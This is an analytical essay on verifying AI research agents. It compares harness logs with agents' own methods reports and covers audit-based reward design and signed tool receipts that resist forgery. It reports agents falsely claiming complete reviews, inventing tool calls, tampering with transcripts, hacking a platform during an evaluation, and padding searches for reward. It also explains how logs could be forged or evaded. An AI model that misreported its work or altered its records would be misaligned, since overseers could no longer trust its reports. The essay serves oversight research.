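*Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) distinguishes between a record that is missing from the search results and one that is missing from the whole collection. Claiming the second requires grounds for believing that the inspection covered every relevant record, including evidence of how the collection indexes its records and how long it keeps them. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a test of how models handle such claims, accepts a negative answer only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question, including its period and collection.

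A general web search can hardly meet this standard, because it returns a ranked selection from an index whose coverage the user doesn't know. If the agent searched ERIC directly and checked every result, a narrower claim might meet it, such as "ERIC returned no randomised trial of school breakfasts from 2015 to 2025 for these search terms".

Negative claims about the agent's own behaviour are easier to establish. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives the example of software scanning all the recorded tool calls to check that an agent never used a particular tool. A rater can similarly establish that no query contained "absenteeism", but only if the log covers every route by which the agent could have searched. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) warns that scanning all the supplied text does not show that the record captured every channel. For example, a sub-agent's searches could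 be in a separate log.

Failed searches need their own label too. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes labelling each piece of evidence that a task requires as resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. If any required item isn't resolved, the agent has to name it and either withhold its conclusion or pass the decision to a person.

Even a complete search of published studies may miss contrary evidence, because researchers and journals publish null results less often than positive ones. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) calls the resulting distortion the null result gap, $\Delta$. It is the share of hypotheses in the literature that are presented as successful, minus the share that are true. If a field reported success for 90% of its hypotheses and 60% were true, $\Delta$ would be 0.3. A retrieval log won't show a breakfast trial that found nothing and was never published.

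### Agents that look for what they already believe

Whether an agent finds contrary evidence also depends on what it searches for. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) studied this with difficult short-answer questions and a fixed library of documents, labelled to show which ones support each answer. Six models first answered from memory, with four attempts per question, and on average gave the right answer at least once for 26.1% of the questions. The models then received a working search tool, but with every document that supported the right answer removed from the library. The average fell to 6.2%, and every model did worse than it had without searching. MiniMax M2.5 had the largest drop, from 44.5% to 8.0%.

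Fan and colleagues conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses from memory, and struggle when they find no confirmation. The size of the drop partly reflects the set-up. The prompt for the memory test instructed models to commit to their best guess, while the default prompt for the search agents instructed them to provide cross-checked evidence and note uncertainty. Some of the remaining documents also looked relevant but didn't help. And if an agent can't find a source for an answer it remembers, a reader of a cited synthesis would want it to withhold that answer.

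The queries provide more direct evidence. For each query, Fan and colleagues traced where its key information had first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries drew on information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result, and the share passed 60% later in the runs. A good searcher also thinks of terms like "absenteeism" without reading them somewhere first, so this doesn't always indicate bias. Repeated searches for a particular answer that no result has mentioned are more suspicious. A rater can look for these if the log contains both the queries and the text of the results.

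A user's opinion can have a similar effect. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that models could not already know the answers. Each collection included documents supporting the right answer and documents supporting a wrong one. In one condition, the user mentioned the wrong answer as a tentative belief and asked the agent to check it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of runs in which a search returned any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 43.5 points. In a run where no search returned such a document, the agent could accurately report that it found no contrary evidence, but only because it had searched poorly.

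Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. Xiao and Yu also point out that their search tool matched keywords, so a model that merely repeated the name the user had mentioned would get more documents about that name, whether or not it favoured that answer.

### Contact and influence

The degrees of contact described earlier, from a search result to a citation, don't measure influence. A source influences a synthesis if the synthesis would have been different had the source been missing or reported something else. An agent can open a page and ignore it, or take its main conclusion from a page it doesn't cite.

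In Fan and colleagues' experiments, agents across four models used between 24.7% and 32.2% of the supporting evidence their searches returned. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds, so the measure misses evidence an agent came back to later.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, traced evidence from the search to the report. Their agents investigated simulated cyberattacks by searching security logs, which is a long way from reviewing literature, but the agents also had to cite their evidence. For each action by the attacker, the benchmark lists the combinations of records that would prove it. If $\mathcal{B}_q$ is the set of combinations for action $q$, a set of records $S$ proves the action when

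$$\exists B \in \mathcal{B}_q : B \subseteq S.$$

Wang and colleagues applied this rule first to the records that the agents' searches returned and then to the records that their reports cited. On average across eleven models, the returned records contained enough evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the available logs could prove, but the cited records contained enough for only 25.0%.

They also compared reports on the same attacks before and after they removed the network logs. Some actions lost their support in the later reports even though the remaining logs could still prove them. In 27.3% of these cases, the searches had returned complete evidence but the report didn't cite it. In the rest, the agent had not retrieved enough evidence. Wang and colleagues note that returning a record doesn't prove that the model read or understood it. The model might therefore have overlooked an uncited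 record, considered and dropped it, or used it without citing it.

Opening more pages doesn't guarantee that they will have more influence on an AI's answer. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, MiniMax M2.5 opened a document supporting the right answer in 135 runs with a misleading user, but still gave the user's wrong answer in about 45% of them. That figure may be too high, because it can include incorrect answers that only mention the wrong name. The documents were typically only 17 or 18 words long, so their length doesn't explain the errors. When instructed to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis, MiniMax opened such documents in a larger share of runs, up 7.0 percentage points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The same instruction raised the accuracy of another model, GLM-5, by 30.1 points with almost no change in what it opened.

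Researchers can test whether a source influences a report by changing the evidence and seeing whether the report changes. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, placed a single misleading document among the sources available to deep research agents. The share of reports that endorsed the document's false conclusion, rather than just mentioning or refuting it, rose on average from 0% to 54.7%. Five models had earlier recognised all of these documents as misleading when asked to check them, and three of those models also powered agents in the experiment. How a model judges a source when asked is therefore a poor guide to how that source will affect its report.

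Influence can also have a size. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models a series of biological results and asked after each one how likely a hypothesis was to be true. If the stated probability moves from $p_{k-1}$ to $p_k$, the weight of the new evidence is

$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - \log\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}.$$

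Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that breakfasts raise attendance, and 60% after reading the no-effect study. The odds have fallen from 4 to 1.5, so the study multiplied them by 0.375. If the model still answers 80%, the weight is zero, even though the log shows that it opened the study. A large weight isn't necessarily good either, since Igoe and colleagues found that models tend to change their stated probabilities more than the evidence justifies. The measure avoids asking the model for its reasons, but the probability it states when asked may not match how it treats the study in a synthesis.

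### Recording decisions before the synthesis

One remedy for vague exclusions is to make the agent record each screening decision as a tool call before it starts to write. For the no-effect study, the call would contain the page's address, the decision, the criterion the study failed and a passage from the page that shows the failure. The harness would add the time. *ReviewPilot* already has its model return a rationale and one of five ratings for each record, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), a browser tool for screening abstracts, logs the model, its settings, the prompt version, the criteria and the time of each run.

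Such a log would separate "opened but not used" from "rejected for a stated reason", which an ordinary retrieval log can't do. A rater could also use it to expose the six exclusions in the example, by counting the recorded decisions and checking whether the agent had opened each study. Software can check the quoted passage against the text the model received. *ReviewPilot* flags an exclusion for human review if the cited rule doesn't match or if it can't find the excerpt, but the record stays excluded unless someone follows up on the flag.

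The reason is still the model's own words, however early it writes them. The harness can confirm that the model gave "weak design" as its reason at a certain time, but not that the model acted on it. An early entry does prevent the model from inventing a reason after it has finished the synthesis. It helps less if the model formed its conclusion from the first few pages it opened, before it screened the rest.

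### Applying the criterion to the included studies

A rater can also test whether the agent applied its criterion consistently. "Weak design" is too vague for this, so the rater first has to replace it with a clear question, such as whether the study had a comparison group. Suppose the no-effect study had none, and neither did three of the eight studies the agent opened and cited. In that case, the agent rejected one study for a flaw it accepted in three others. The five sources it saw only as excerpts are less informative, because the agent may not have known their designs.

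The wording of the question can decide the result. In one case from *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), spelling out a criterion's acronyms and changing it from an inclusion to an exclusion criterion raised agreement between models from 0.138 to 0.750, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models also make mistakes when they combine criteria. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a review in which a study needed to meet only one of two criteria, but models sometimes rejected studies that didn't meet both. Asking about each criterion separately and combining the answers in code is safer.

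If a model does the checking, its verdicts will vary as well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a spot check in which GPT-5.6 Luna judged 82 items twice against criteria and gave the same verdict on 71. At that rate, about two verdicts on the 14 cited sources would change on a second pass.

Passing the test doesn't confirm the stated reason. Suppose all eight opened and cited studies had comparison groups and found that attendance rose, while the rejected study had no comparison group and found no effect. "Exclude studies without a comparison group" and "exclude studies that found no effect" would then select the same studies. To tell the two rules apart, the rater needs a study that one rule would exclude and the other would keep.

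### Reversing the finding

The rater can create such a study by editing the one that the agent rejected. The edited version reports that attendance rose by two percentage points, but keeps the same sample, comparison and measurements. The harness then replays the run up to the point where it delivered the page, substitutes the edited version, and lets the agent continue. If the agent rejects the original but accepts the edited version, the finding affected the decision, and "weak design" was at best part of the reason.

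According to *Peer review and the publication process*, reviewers of journal articles tend to accept studies with positive results and reject those with negative ones. To counter this, Button, Bal and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, announced a trial at *BMC Psychology* in which editors and reviewers first judged a study without seeing its results. A harness could similarly hide the results from the model until it has recorded its screening decision. In *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), a model tested as a reviewer failed a test for the same bias towards positive results.

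A single comparison proves little, because a model may change its decision when nothing else has changed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models repeatedly compared pairs of responses, and about 14% of their verdicts changed on a rerun. If exclusion decisions were equally unstable, one run of each version would produce a misleading difference about one time in seven. The rate varied widely between questions, with no changes on many and nearly half the verdicts changing on others. The rater should therefore rerun the original version several times first, to see how stable this particular decision is.

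The number of repeats depends on how large the difference is. If the agent rejects the original every time and accepts the edited version every time, four runs of each are enough. A split that clean would occur by chance about 3% of the time with four runs of each version, and 10% with three. For partial differences, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true rates at which the agent rejects the two versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the rater needs roughly

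$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs of each version. If the agent rejects the original 90% of the time and the edited version 50% of the time, $n$ is about 17. If the second rate is 70%, $n$ is about 59. The formula is optimistic for small samples, so 25 and 75 would be safer. Ten runs of each version, with 9 rejections of the original and 5 of the edited study, would not settle the matter, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time.

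That is a lot of work for one exclusion, so it makes sense only for studies that could change the conclusion, as the no-effect study could. A rater who tests many exclusions should also expect false alarms, because at the 5% level about one in twenty tests will show a difference when there is none.

It is also hard to change only a finding, because the abstract, tables and discussion all have to match the new result. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) had people check edited papers, and they disagreed about 33% of the edits to findings and 40% of the edits to conclusions, partly because some of the edits were ambiguous. If the study is well known, the model may also have learned the real result in training. And sometimes the finding legitimately affects how much the design matters. A trial with 60 pupils may be too small to detect a two-point rise,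 so failing to find one is weak evidence that there was no rise, but a clear effect in the same trial would be harder to dismiss.

If the decision doesn't change, the finding probably wasn't decisive, but the agent may still have excluded the study for some reason other than its design, such as an obscure journal or the page's position in the context. The rater can test the stated reason more directly by keeping the finding of no effect and giving the study a proper comparison group. If the agent still leaves it out, weak design probably wasn't the reason. Both tests show how the agent tends to decide under these conditions, which is strong evidence, though not a record, of why it dropped the study in the original run.

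## Which record a rater should trust

Rerunning an agent on edited studies is too slow for routine use, so most raters have to judge from existing records. In the school breakfast example, the methods report mentions a search of ERIC, but the retrieval log contains only six calls to a general web search tool. A rater should believe the log about which searches the agent ran. Trusting the log over the report would be a mistake for some of the report's other statements, and even for searches it is right only under conditions that don't always hold.

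### The argument for the log

The argument has three premises:

1. If a process records an action as it happens and gains nothing from a good rating, its record is better evidence of the action than an account that the rated party writes later.
2. A harness records each tool call as it happens, gains nothing from a good rating, and keeps the log where the model cannot edit it.
3. The model writes the methods report after the search, and the rating applies to the model's own work.

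So a rater should trust the log when the two records disagree about an action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a similar argument by Chan and colleagues, who want activity logs and other monitoring from outside the agent because an agent may not describe itself reliably.

### Routine records in courts and surveys

The preference for records made at the time is much older than AI. Under the hearsay rule, US courts generally don't accept an out-of-court statement as proof of what it asserts. The notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) list perception, memory and narration as the factors to consider in evaluating a witness. A methods report can go wrong on all three, because the harness may have delivered only part of a page, compaction may have removed the early searches from the context, and the model may have borrowed its wording from published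 reviews.

Business records are an exception to the hearsay rule. Under Rule 803(6), which vLex reprints, a court can admit a record if someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event it describes. The business must also have made such records as a regular practice, and a custodian or another qualified person has to confirm this. According to Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the court excludes the record if the opponent shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

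A log that a harness writes for every run fits this description fairly well. A log fits less well if the company records only the runs it expects outsiders to grade. The parallel is limited because the rule determines whether a court may consider a record, not whether the record outweighs a witness who contradicts it.

A methods report may be closer to the machine-generated output covered by draft Rule 707. Under that rule, courts would regulate such output before trial in essentially the same way as expert testimony, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). An expert's opinion needs a sound method behind it, and the existence of the opinion doesn't show that there was one.

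Surveys offer a more direct test, because researchers have often compared what people say about their phone and social media use with logs of it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 such comparisons from 44 studies. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, so logged use accounted for only about 14% of the variation in reports. In a related analysis of 49 comparisons, the average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only three, an overestimate in 23 and an underestimate in 23.

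People have no obvious reason to skew these figures in one direction, and their errors went both ways. Parry and colleagues point to the difficulty of recalling frequent, scattered behaviour. An agent that has run 50 searches may have a similar difficulty if they are no longer in its context. But if its training rewarded the appearance of thorough work, its errors are less likely to balance out.

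The survey research also gives a reason to keep the self-report. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, an app tracked the phones of 495 adolescents. It recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use, and the adolescents' own reports after the tracking averaged 1.63 hours, though individual errors may have cancelled out. The app covered only phones, so the researchers had to rely on the adolescents' reports to learn that about 94% of their social media use took place there. The adolescents' reports on the past year also correlated with internalizing symptoms, a category that includes anxiety, while the app's figures did not. The paper recommends using both measures. An agent's methods report can likewise add to the log, for example by mentioning a search the agent ran through a tool the log doesn't cover.

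### Conditions that can fail

The company that operates the harness may have an interest in the rating. A company that sells a research agent decides what the log contains and who can see it, so it can make the agent look better without falsifying anything, by withholding the failed searches. When the same company trains the model, it wants an accurate log, because errors would corrupt its training signal. An outsider therefore has more reason to doubt a log than the developer does.

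The model may also tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to the research organisation METR, agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of fake tool calls. Before trusting a log, the rater therefore has to know that the harness wrote the entries and that the agent could not change them.

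Even a genuine log may be incomplete, and then a missing entry doesn't disprove a claim. Under Rule 803(7), courts can treat a missing entry as evidence that something did not happen, but only if the business regularly recorded matters of that kind and nothing suggests the record is untrustworthy. By the same standard, the lack of an ERIC search in the log counts against the breakfast agent only if the harness records every search, including those by sub-agents. If it doesn't, the claim is *unconfirmed*, and a rater who treats unconfirmed claims as false will penalise some honest agents. The claim is *contradicted* if the log contains something incompatible with it, such as an error for every attempt to reach ERIC.

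The premise about the methods report is also weaker than it looks. A model doesn't stand to lose money or reputation, as a witness might, and it can write an accurate report if the tool calls are still in its context. The premise requires only the weaker claim that training may have favoured reports that please raters. If the harness gave the model a list of its tool calls, as suggested earlier, the methods report would be more accurate, but mainly because it repeated the log, so it would add little independent evidence.

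### Which record decides which claim

The argument covers actions, and a methods report contains other kinds of statement too.

| Type of claim | Example | What decides | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "I searched ERIC" | The log | Whether the query was any good |
| Count | "I read 20 studies in full" | The log, once the rater has defined "study" and "read" | How much of the text the model used |
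| Content of a source | "The trial found a two-point rise" | The page itself, ideally the copy in the log | Whether the source is right |
| Reason | "I excluded six studies for weak design" | Neither record, although the log can show that the agent never opened a study | Whether the stated reason led to the decision |
| Absence of evidence | "I found no contrary evidence" | The log, for what the searches returned | Whether contrary evidence exists elsewhere |

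Counts need the most care, because the same log can support several of them. The breakfast searches produced 60 results, 44 distinct pages and 9 opened pages, so a report of 44 screened pages and a report of 60 screened results could both be accurate. A rater should therefore object to a count only if no reasonable definition makes it true.

The methods report and the list of tool calls don't show whether the synthesis reports a source's content accurately. If the synthesis gives a two-point rise and the page gives a rise of 0.2 points, the synthesis is wrong even if both records show that the agent read the page. A log that includes the retrieved text helps here only because it preserves the version of the page that the model received.

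The row on reasons is the only one where the methods report offers something an ordinary log lacks. Without the report, a rater may not learn that the agent applied a criterion at all. Once the report states a criterion, the rater can use tests like those in the section on exclusions to check whether it fits the agent's behaviour.

A model's admissions of failure deserve more trust than its claims of success. If a model writes "I could not open three of the papers I cite", it gives the rater a reason to mark it down, so training is unlikely to favour false admissions. This changes if the developer rewards admissions, as OpenAI did to reduce o3's false claims. A model could then learn to admit to gaps that don't exist. The rater can check admissions as easily as claims of success, because a complete log records failed attempts to open a page.

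### What a claim is worth without a log

Many raters have no log and must decide how far to trust a claim such as "I reviewed everything". The results of OverclaimBench, the file-review test described earlier, allow a rough calculation. Agents touched every file in 366 runs, and in another 409 they falsely claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues do not report how many of the 366 agents that touched every file also claimed completeness. If $k$ of them did, the share of such claims that were true is

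$$\frac{k}{k+409} \le \frac{366}{366+409} = \frac{366}{775} \approx 47\%.$$

A claim of a complete review was true at most 47% of the time. Agents touched every file in 366 of the 1,140 runs, so before reading the brief, a rater would have put the chance of a complete review at 32%. The claim raises that estimate by at most 15 percentage points. If agents made the claim in only half of the 366 runs, its accuracy falls to 31%, and reading it barely changes the rater's estimate.

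The bound is 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never touched every file, and 69% for Grok-4.6, which seldom claimed completeness falsely. It depends on a lenient rule that counts a file as touched if the agent received even one line of it. Agents received every unique line in only 19.3% of runs (about 220), so if "complete" means every line, at most about 220 of the 629 claims (35%) were true.

These figures come from demanding file reviews, mostly of code, and could be quite different for a literature search. They are a reason to give little or no credit to an unverified claim of thoroughness, but not to assume it is false.

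### Whether people can use logs

A log helps only if the rater can find the relevant entries and interpret them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with developers that suggest people spot-check instead of reading everything.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and displays its plan, a written description of each action, and screenshots. Participants in the first study found this trace wordy, repetitive and hard to return to after a break. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated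 it, and only three participants noticed.

Much of the trace was text written by the agent, so it was not strictly a log. During a pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two items in the cart. This failure is stronger evidence against trusting an agent's narration than against trusting logs. A list of the changes the website had accepted might have prevented it.

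The second study compared three summaries of a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown an explanation with citations, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Readers of a methods report can make the same mistake, because a sensible list of databases and criteria can reassure them even if the agent carried out the steps badly.

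For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the original, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the improvement came from rejecting fewer correct answers. With the new display, they found errors in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were more confident when they missed one (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). With only 12 participants, the study was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

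Some of that confidence may have come from the green tick beside each requirement marked as met. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also received a tick. This kind of display repeats the agent's overclaims in a more persuasive form.

Better displays can help. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 20 people with experience of coding agents examined traces from real sessions, either as raw terminal output from the coding tool OpenCode or in a visual display called VibeTrace. The results favoured VibeTrace for understanding what the agent had done and for locating errors. Raw terminal output is easier to beat than Magentic-UI's display, which may partly explain why the two papers reach different conclusions.

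Raters of a literature search don't need to read most of the trace. Code can reduce the breakfast log to a few figures, such as the number of searches, the pages opened and the citations that match nothing in the log. A person can compare these with the methods report in a minute or two. The summary has to come from the harness's entries rather than from the model, and it should show mismatches and gaps prominently instead of listing every check that passed.

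No display can show whether the agent searched widely enough. One participant in the final study was "sort of trusting the model is doing this complete search" and felt able to check only individual facts. Someone who knows the field still has to judge whether six web searches are enough to find the important trials on school breakfasts.

### Sound reports from faulty runs

A rater who relies on the log can also be too harsh. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 data-analysis tasks from industrial quality control. Many steps are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, an analyst should not calculate how reliably a process meets its limits until a control chart shows that the process is stable. The automatic score penalises a forbidden calculation even if the agent leaves the result out of its report.

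Experts in quality control then reviewed 40 decisions in which the earlier check had failed. 17% of these decisions were correct according to the automatic score, and 50% according to the experts. Both figures are weighted to represent the larger set of decisions. Of the 32 decisions that the automatic score marked as errors, 15 produced reports the experts found acceptable. In these, the agent had withheld the invalid result or used a method the experts considered a valid substitute. The other 17 reports drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence didn't justify.

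The difference doesn't show that the trace was inaccurate. The agents had run the forbidden calculations, but the experts were judging whether the reports relied on them. A rater of literature searches could also mistake a logged action for reliance by applying a rule such as "never open a retracted paper". An agent that opens one, notices the retraction and drops the paper has done nothing wrong. The log can show that the agent opened the paper, but the rater needs the synthesis to see whether the agent relied on the paper's findings.

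An agent can also write an unsound report after a clean process. The experts reviewed another 20 decisions in which the check had succeeded and the agent was free to continue. By the automatic score, 90% of these decisions were correct, but the experts judged only 75% correct. In six of the reports, the agent claimed more than the evidence supported.

*DMAIC-Bench* scores an agent on a trace the agent writes, which the scorer compares with an independent log of the data the agent received. That log doesn't record calculations inside the agent's workspace, which limits what can be concluded from 174 errors where the trace lists a correctly calculated warning before the forbidden analysis. Peng and colleagues point out that a single script can run both calculations, so the order doesn't show that the agent saw the warning before going ahead.

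Three models read the same material as the experts and differed widely on how many of the 40 reports relied on invalid evidence. They estimated 30%, 52% and 72%, compared with the experts' unweighted 45%. GPT-6 Astra, which gave the highest estimate, flagged every report that the experts had faulted, but also half of those they had cleared. All three models agreed on 34 of the full set of 60 reports, and there they matched the experts 88% of the time. A developer could accept the unanimous verdicts and send the rest to people, but about one in eight of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

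### Rewards for reports and for logs

When a developer uses ratings to train a model, the record that raters see also affects how the model behaves in future. If they see only the methods report, training will improve the report whether or not it improves the search, and it may favour false claims over honest admissions. Smyth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness.

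Rewarding visible features of the log creates a different problem. If the developer awards points for the number of queries, the agent can easily earn them by repeating a search with trivial changes, and if opening pages is rewarded, it can open pages it never uses. Neither would improve the search, even though the log would be accurate.

Evidence that agents pad their searches in this way is indirect. Reinforcement learning research has shown that optimising a measurable substitute for a goal can raise the score while harming the goal itself. Onweller and colleagues found that citations got worse as agents made more tool calls, though nobody had rewarded the calls. The Hugging Face incident is more relevant, because agents there tampered with transcripts they expected a scorer to inspect.

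In an experiment, Peng and colleagues told agents that justified stopping would count as completing the task, and that invalid continuation would earn no credit. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% when it should have stopped or changed course, but fell from 82% to 67% when it should have continued. Most other models changed much less. The experiment changed the agents' instructions, not their training, but a reward for admitting incomplete searches could have a similar effect and lead some agents to stop early. Developers can test for this by giving agents two versions of a task, one in which the search can be completed and one in which it can't.

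A safer target, as suggested earlier, is agreement between the two records. The grader gives no points for the volume of searching and subtracts points for any claim that the log contradicts. Checking every run may cost too much, but the developer can audit a random share $a$ of them. Suppose a false claim earns $b$ extra points if nobody catches it, an audit catches a share $d$ of false claims, and the agent then forfeits the $b$ points and pays a penalty $F$. The expected gain from a false claim is

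$$(1-ad)\,b - ad\,F,$$

which is negative when

$$ad > \frac{b}{b+F}.$$

If the gain is 1 point and the penalty is 9, a developer with a perfect check has to audit just over 10% of runs. The model judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested caught 26 of 63 unsupported claims, or 41%, so a developer using that judge would have to audit about 24% of runs. If the penalty were only 1 point, even auditing every run with that judge would not be enough.

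A large penalty does more harm when the judge wrongly rejects an honest claim. The same judge also rejected 7 of the 36 claims that the human coder accepted. At an audit rate of 24% and a penalty of 9, an honest claim worth 1 point would earn only about 0.53 on average, and the model might learn to say as little as possible. It makes sense to limit large penalties to facts that code can check reliably, such as whether the harness opened a page, and to claims that are contradicted rather than unconfirmed. The developer also has to require the model to report certain facts, such as which databases it searched and which pages failed to open, or it could avoid every penalty by leaving them out.

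Audits work best if the model can't tell which runs they will cover, because it could otherwise learn to be accurate only in those. The developer can choose which runs to audit after they have ended. Even a grader that inspects an entire run can return a single score for it, as Smyth and colleagues note. If an excellent synthesis contains one false sentence about ERIC, a high overall score will reinforce that sentence too. A separate score for the methods report would let the developer reward the synthesis and penalise the false claim.

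## Making the log hard to forge

A rater who marks a model down for contradicting the log needs to know that the log is genuine. The model, the company that operates the harness and the search provider could each falsify part of it, and a safeguard against one of them may not prevent falsification by the others.

| Party | What it could falsify | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its account of the search, and any record it can write to | A log outside its reach, with receipts signed by a key it doesn't have |
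| The operator of the harness | Any entry, when the harness writes it or later | Against later changes, a hash tree whose top hash outsiders hold; against false entries, evidence from outside the company |
| The search provider | The list of results or the text of a page | An independent copy of the page, from a witnessed connection or an archive |

In the school breakfast example, the model could invent a search of ERIC, the operator could delete the entries for the three failed attempts to open a page, and the search provider could return an altered copy of a trial. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) warns that a compromised or faulty agent can omit, alter or invent entries in a record it writes itself.

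### What a receipt contains

A *receipt* is a signed record of one tool call. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a harness called NabaOS that produces a receipt for every call and stores it before passing the tool's output to the model. Applied to one of the six breakfast searches, its main fields would look like this:

| Field | Breakfast example | What a rater can check with it |
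|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code | Whether a receipt that the model cites exists |
| Tool name | General web search | Whether the agent used ERIC or something else |
| Input hash | Fingerprint of the query | Whether the query in the log is the one the agent sent |
| Output hash | Fingerprint of the results | Whether the results in the log are the ones the tool returned |
| Result count | 10 | Whether the six searches add up to 60 results |
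| Time | To the millisecond | The order of the calls |
| Signature | A code computed with a secret key | Whether someone with the key issued the receipt |

Basu uses SHA-256, a function that turns a text of any length into a 64-character code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, so if someone edits a stored query, it will no longer match the receipt. But a rater can't read the query from its hash, so the log also has to keep the query and the results.

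The signature protects the receipt itself. NabaOS computes it with a method called HMAC, which hashes the fields together with a secret key $K$:

$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC}_K(\text{identifier} \mid \text{tool} \mid \text{input hash} \mid \text{output hash} \mid \text{time}).$$

The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier but never the key. If its account lists a search of ERIC under an invented identifier, the harness will find no such receipt. A complete false receipt would also need the correct signature, which the model would have a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of guessing.

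Basu's printed formula for the signature doesn't include the result count, although Basu writes that any change to the count will invalidate the signature. So someone who could edit the stored receipts could change a count of 10 to 20 without the key. A rater with the original results could still check them against the output hash and recount them, but it would be simpler to sign the count too.

HMAC has a more basic limitation for outsiders. To check a signature, a rater has to recompute it with the same key, so anyone who can check a receipt can also make one. If the operator shared the key with an outside rater, either of them could produce a valid receipt for a search of ERIC that never happened, and nobody could tell from the receipt which of them had made it. If the operator keeps the key, the rater has to take the operator's word that the signatures are valid. HMAC receipts help an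 honest operator catch a model's false claims but, as Figuera points out, they can't defend against a compromised operator.

Public-key signatures solve part of this problem. The operator signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) presents a program that signs receipts this way. It runs separately, between the agent and its tools, which keeps the private key out of the agent's process. In 40 test calls, it correctly distinguished successful calls, errors reported by a tool, requests that a tool rejected before running them, and crashes.

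The operator can still sign a false receipt, and a tool that misreports its results will produce a false receipt with a valid signature. Maxwell's tool also misses any call that the agent makes another way, such as through the command line.

The large AI providers don't yet offer outsiders receipts of this kind. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed documentation from May 2026 for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. All four had features for tracking retrieved sources and citations, but none made those records tamper-evident. Anthropic and Google sign parts of the model's reasoning, and Google also signs tool calls. These signatures let the provider check its own output when a developer sends it back, but they don't let a third party verify where the output came from.

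### How well receipts catch false claims

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 made-up agent responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained an inserted error, with 200 responses for each of six error types.

| Inserted error | Share caught | Possible counterpart in the breakfast search |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never ran | 94.2% | "I searched ERIC" |
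| A false claim that a search found nothing | 91.3% | "No study found a null effect" |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% | A two-point rise, when the page gives 0.2 points |
| A wrong count | 87.6% | "80 results", when the tool returned 60 |
| An inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% | "The trial was well designed", when the excerpt doesn't mention the design |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% | The citation that appears nowhere in the log |

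NabaOS also flagged 4% of the correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The best alternative in the test, a classifier that judges a response by features of its text, caught 68% of the errors and flagged 10% of the correct responses.

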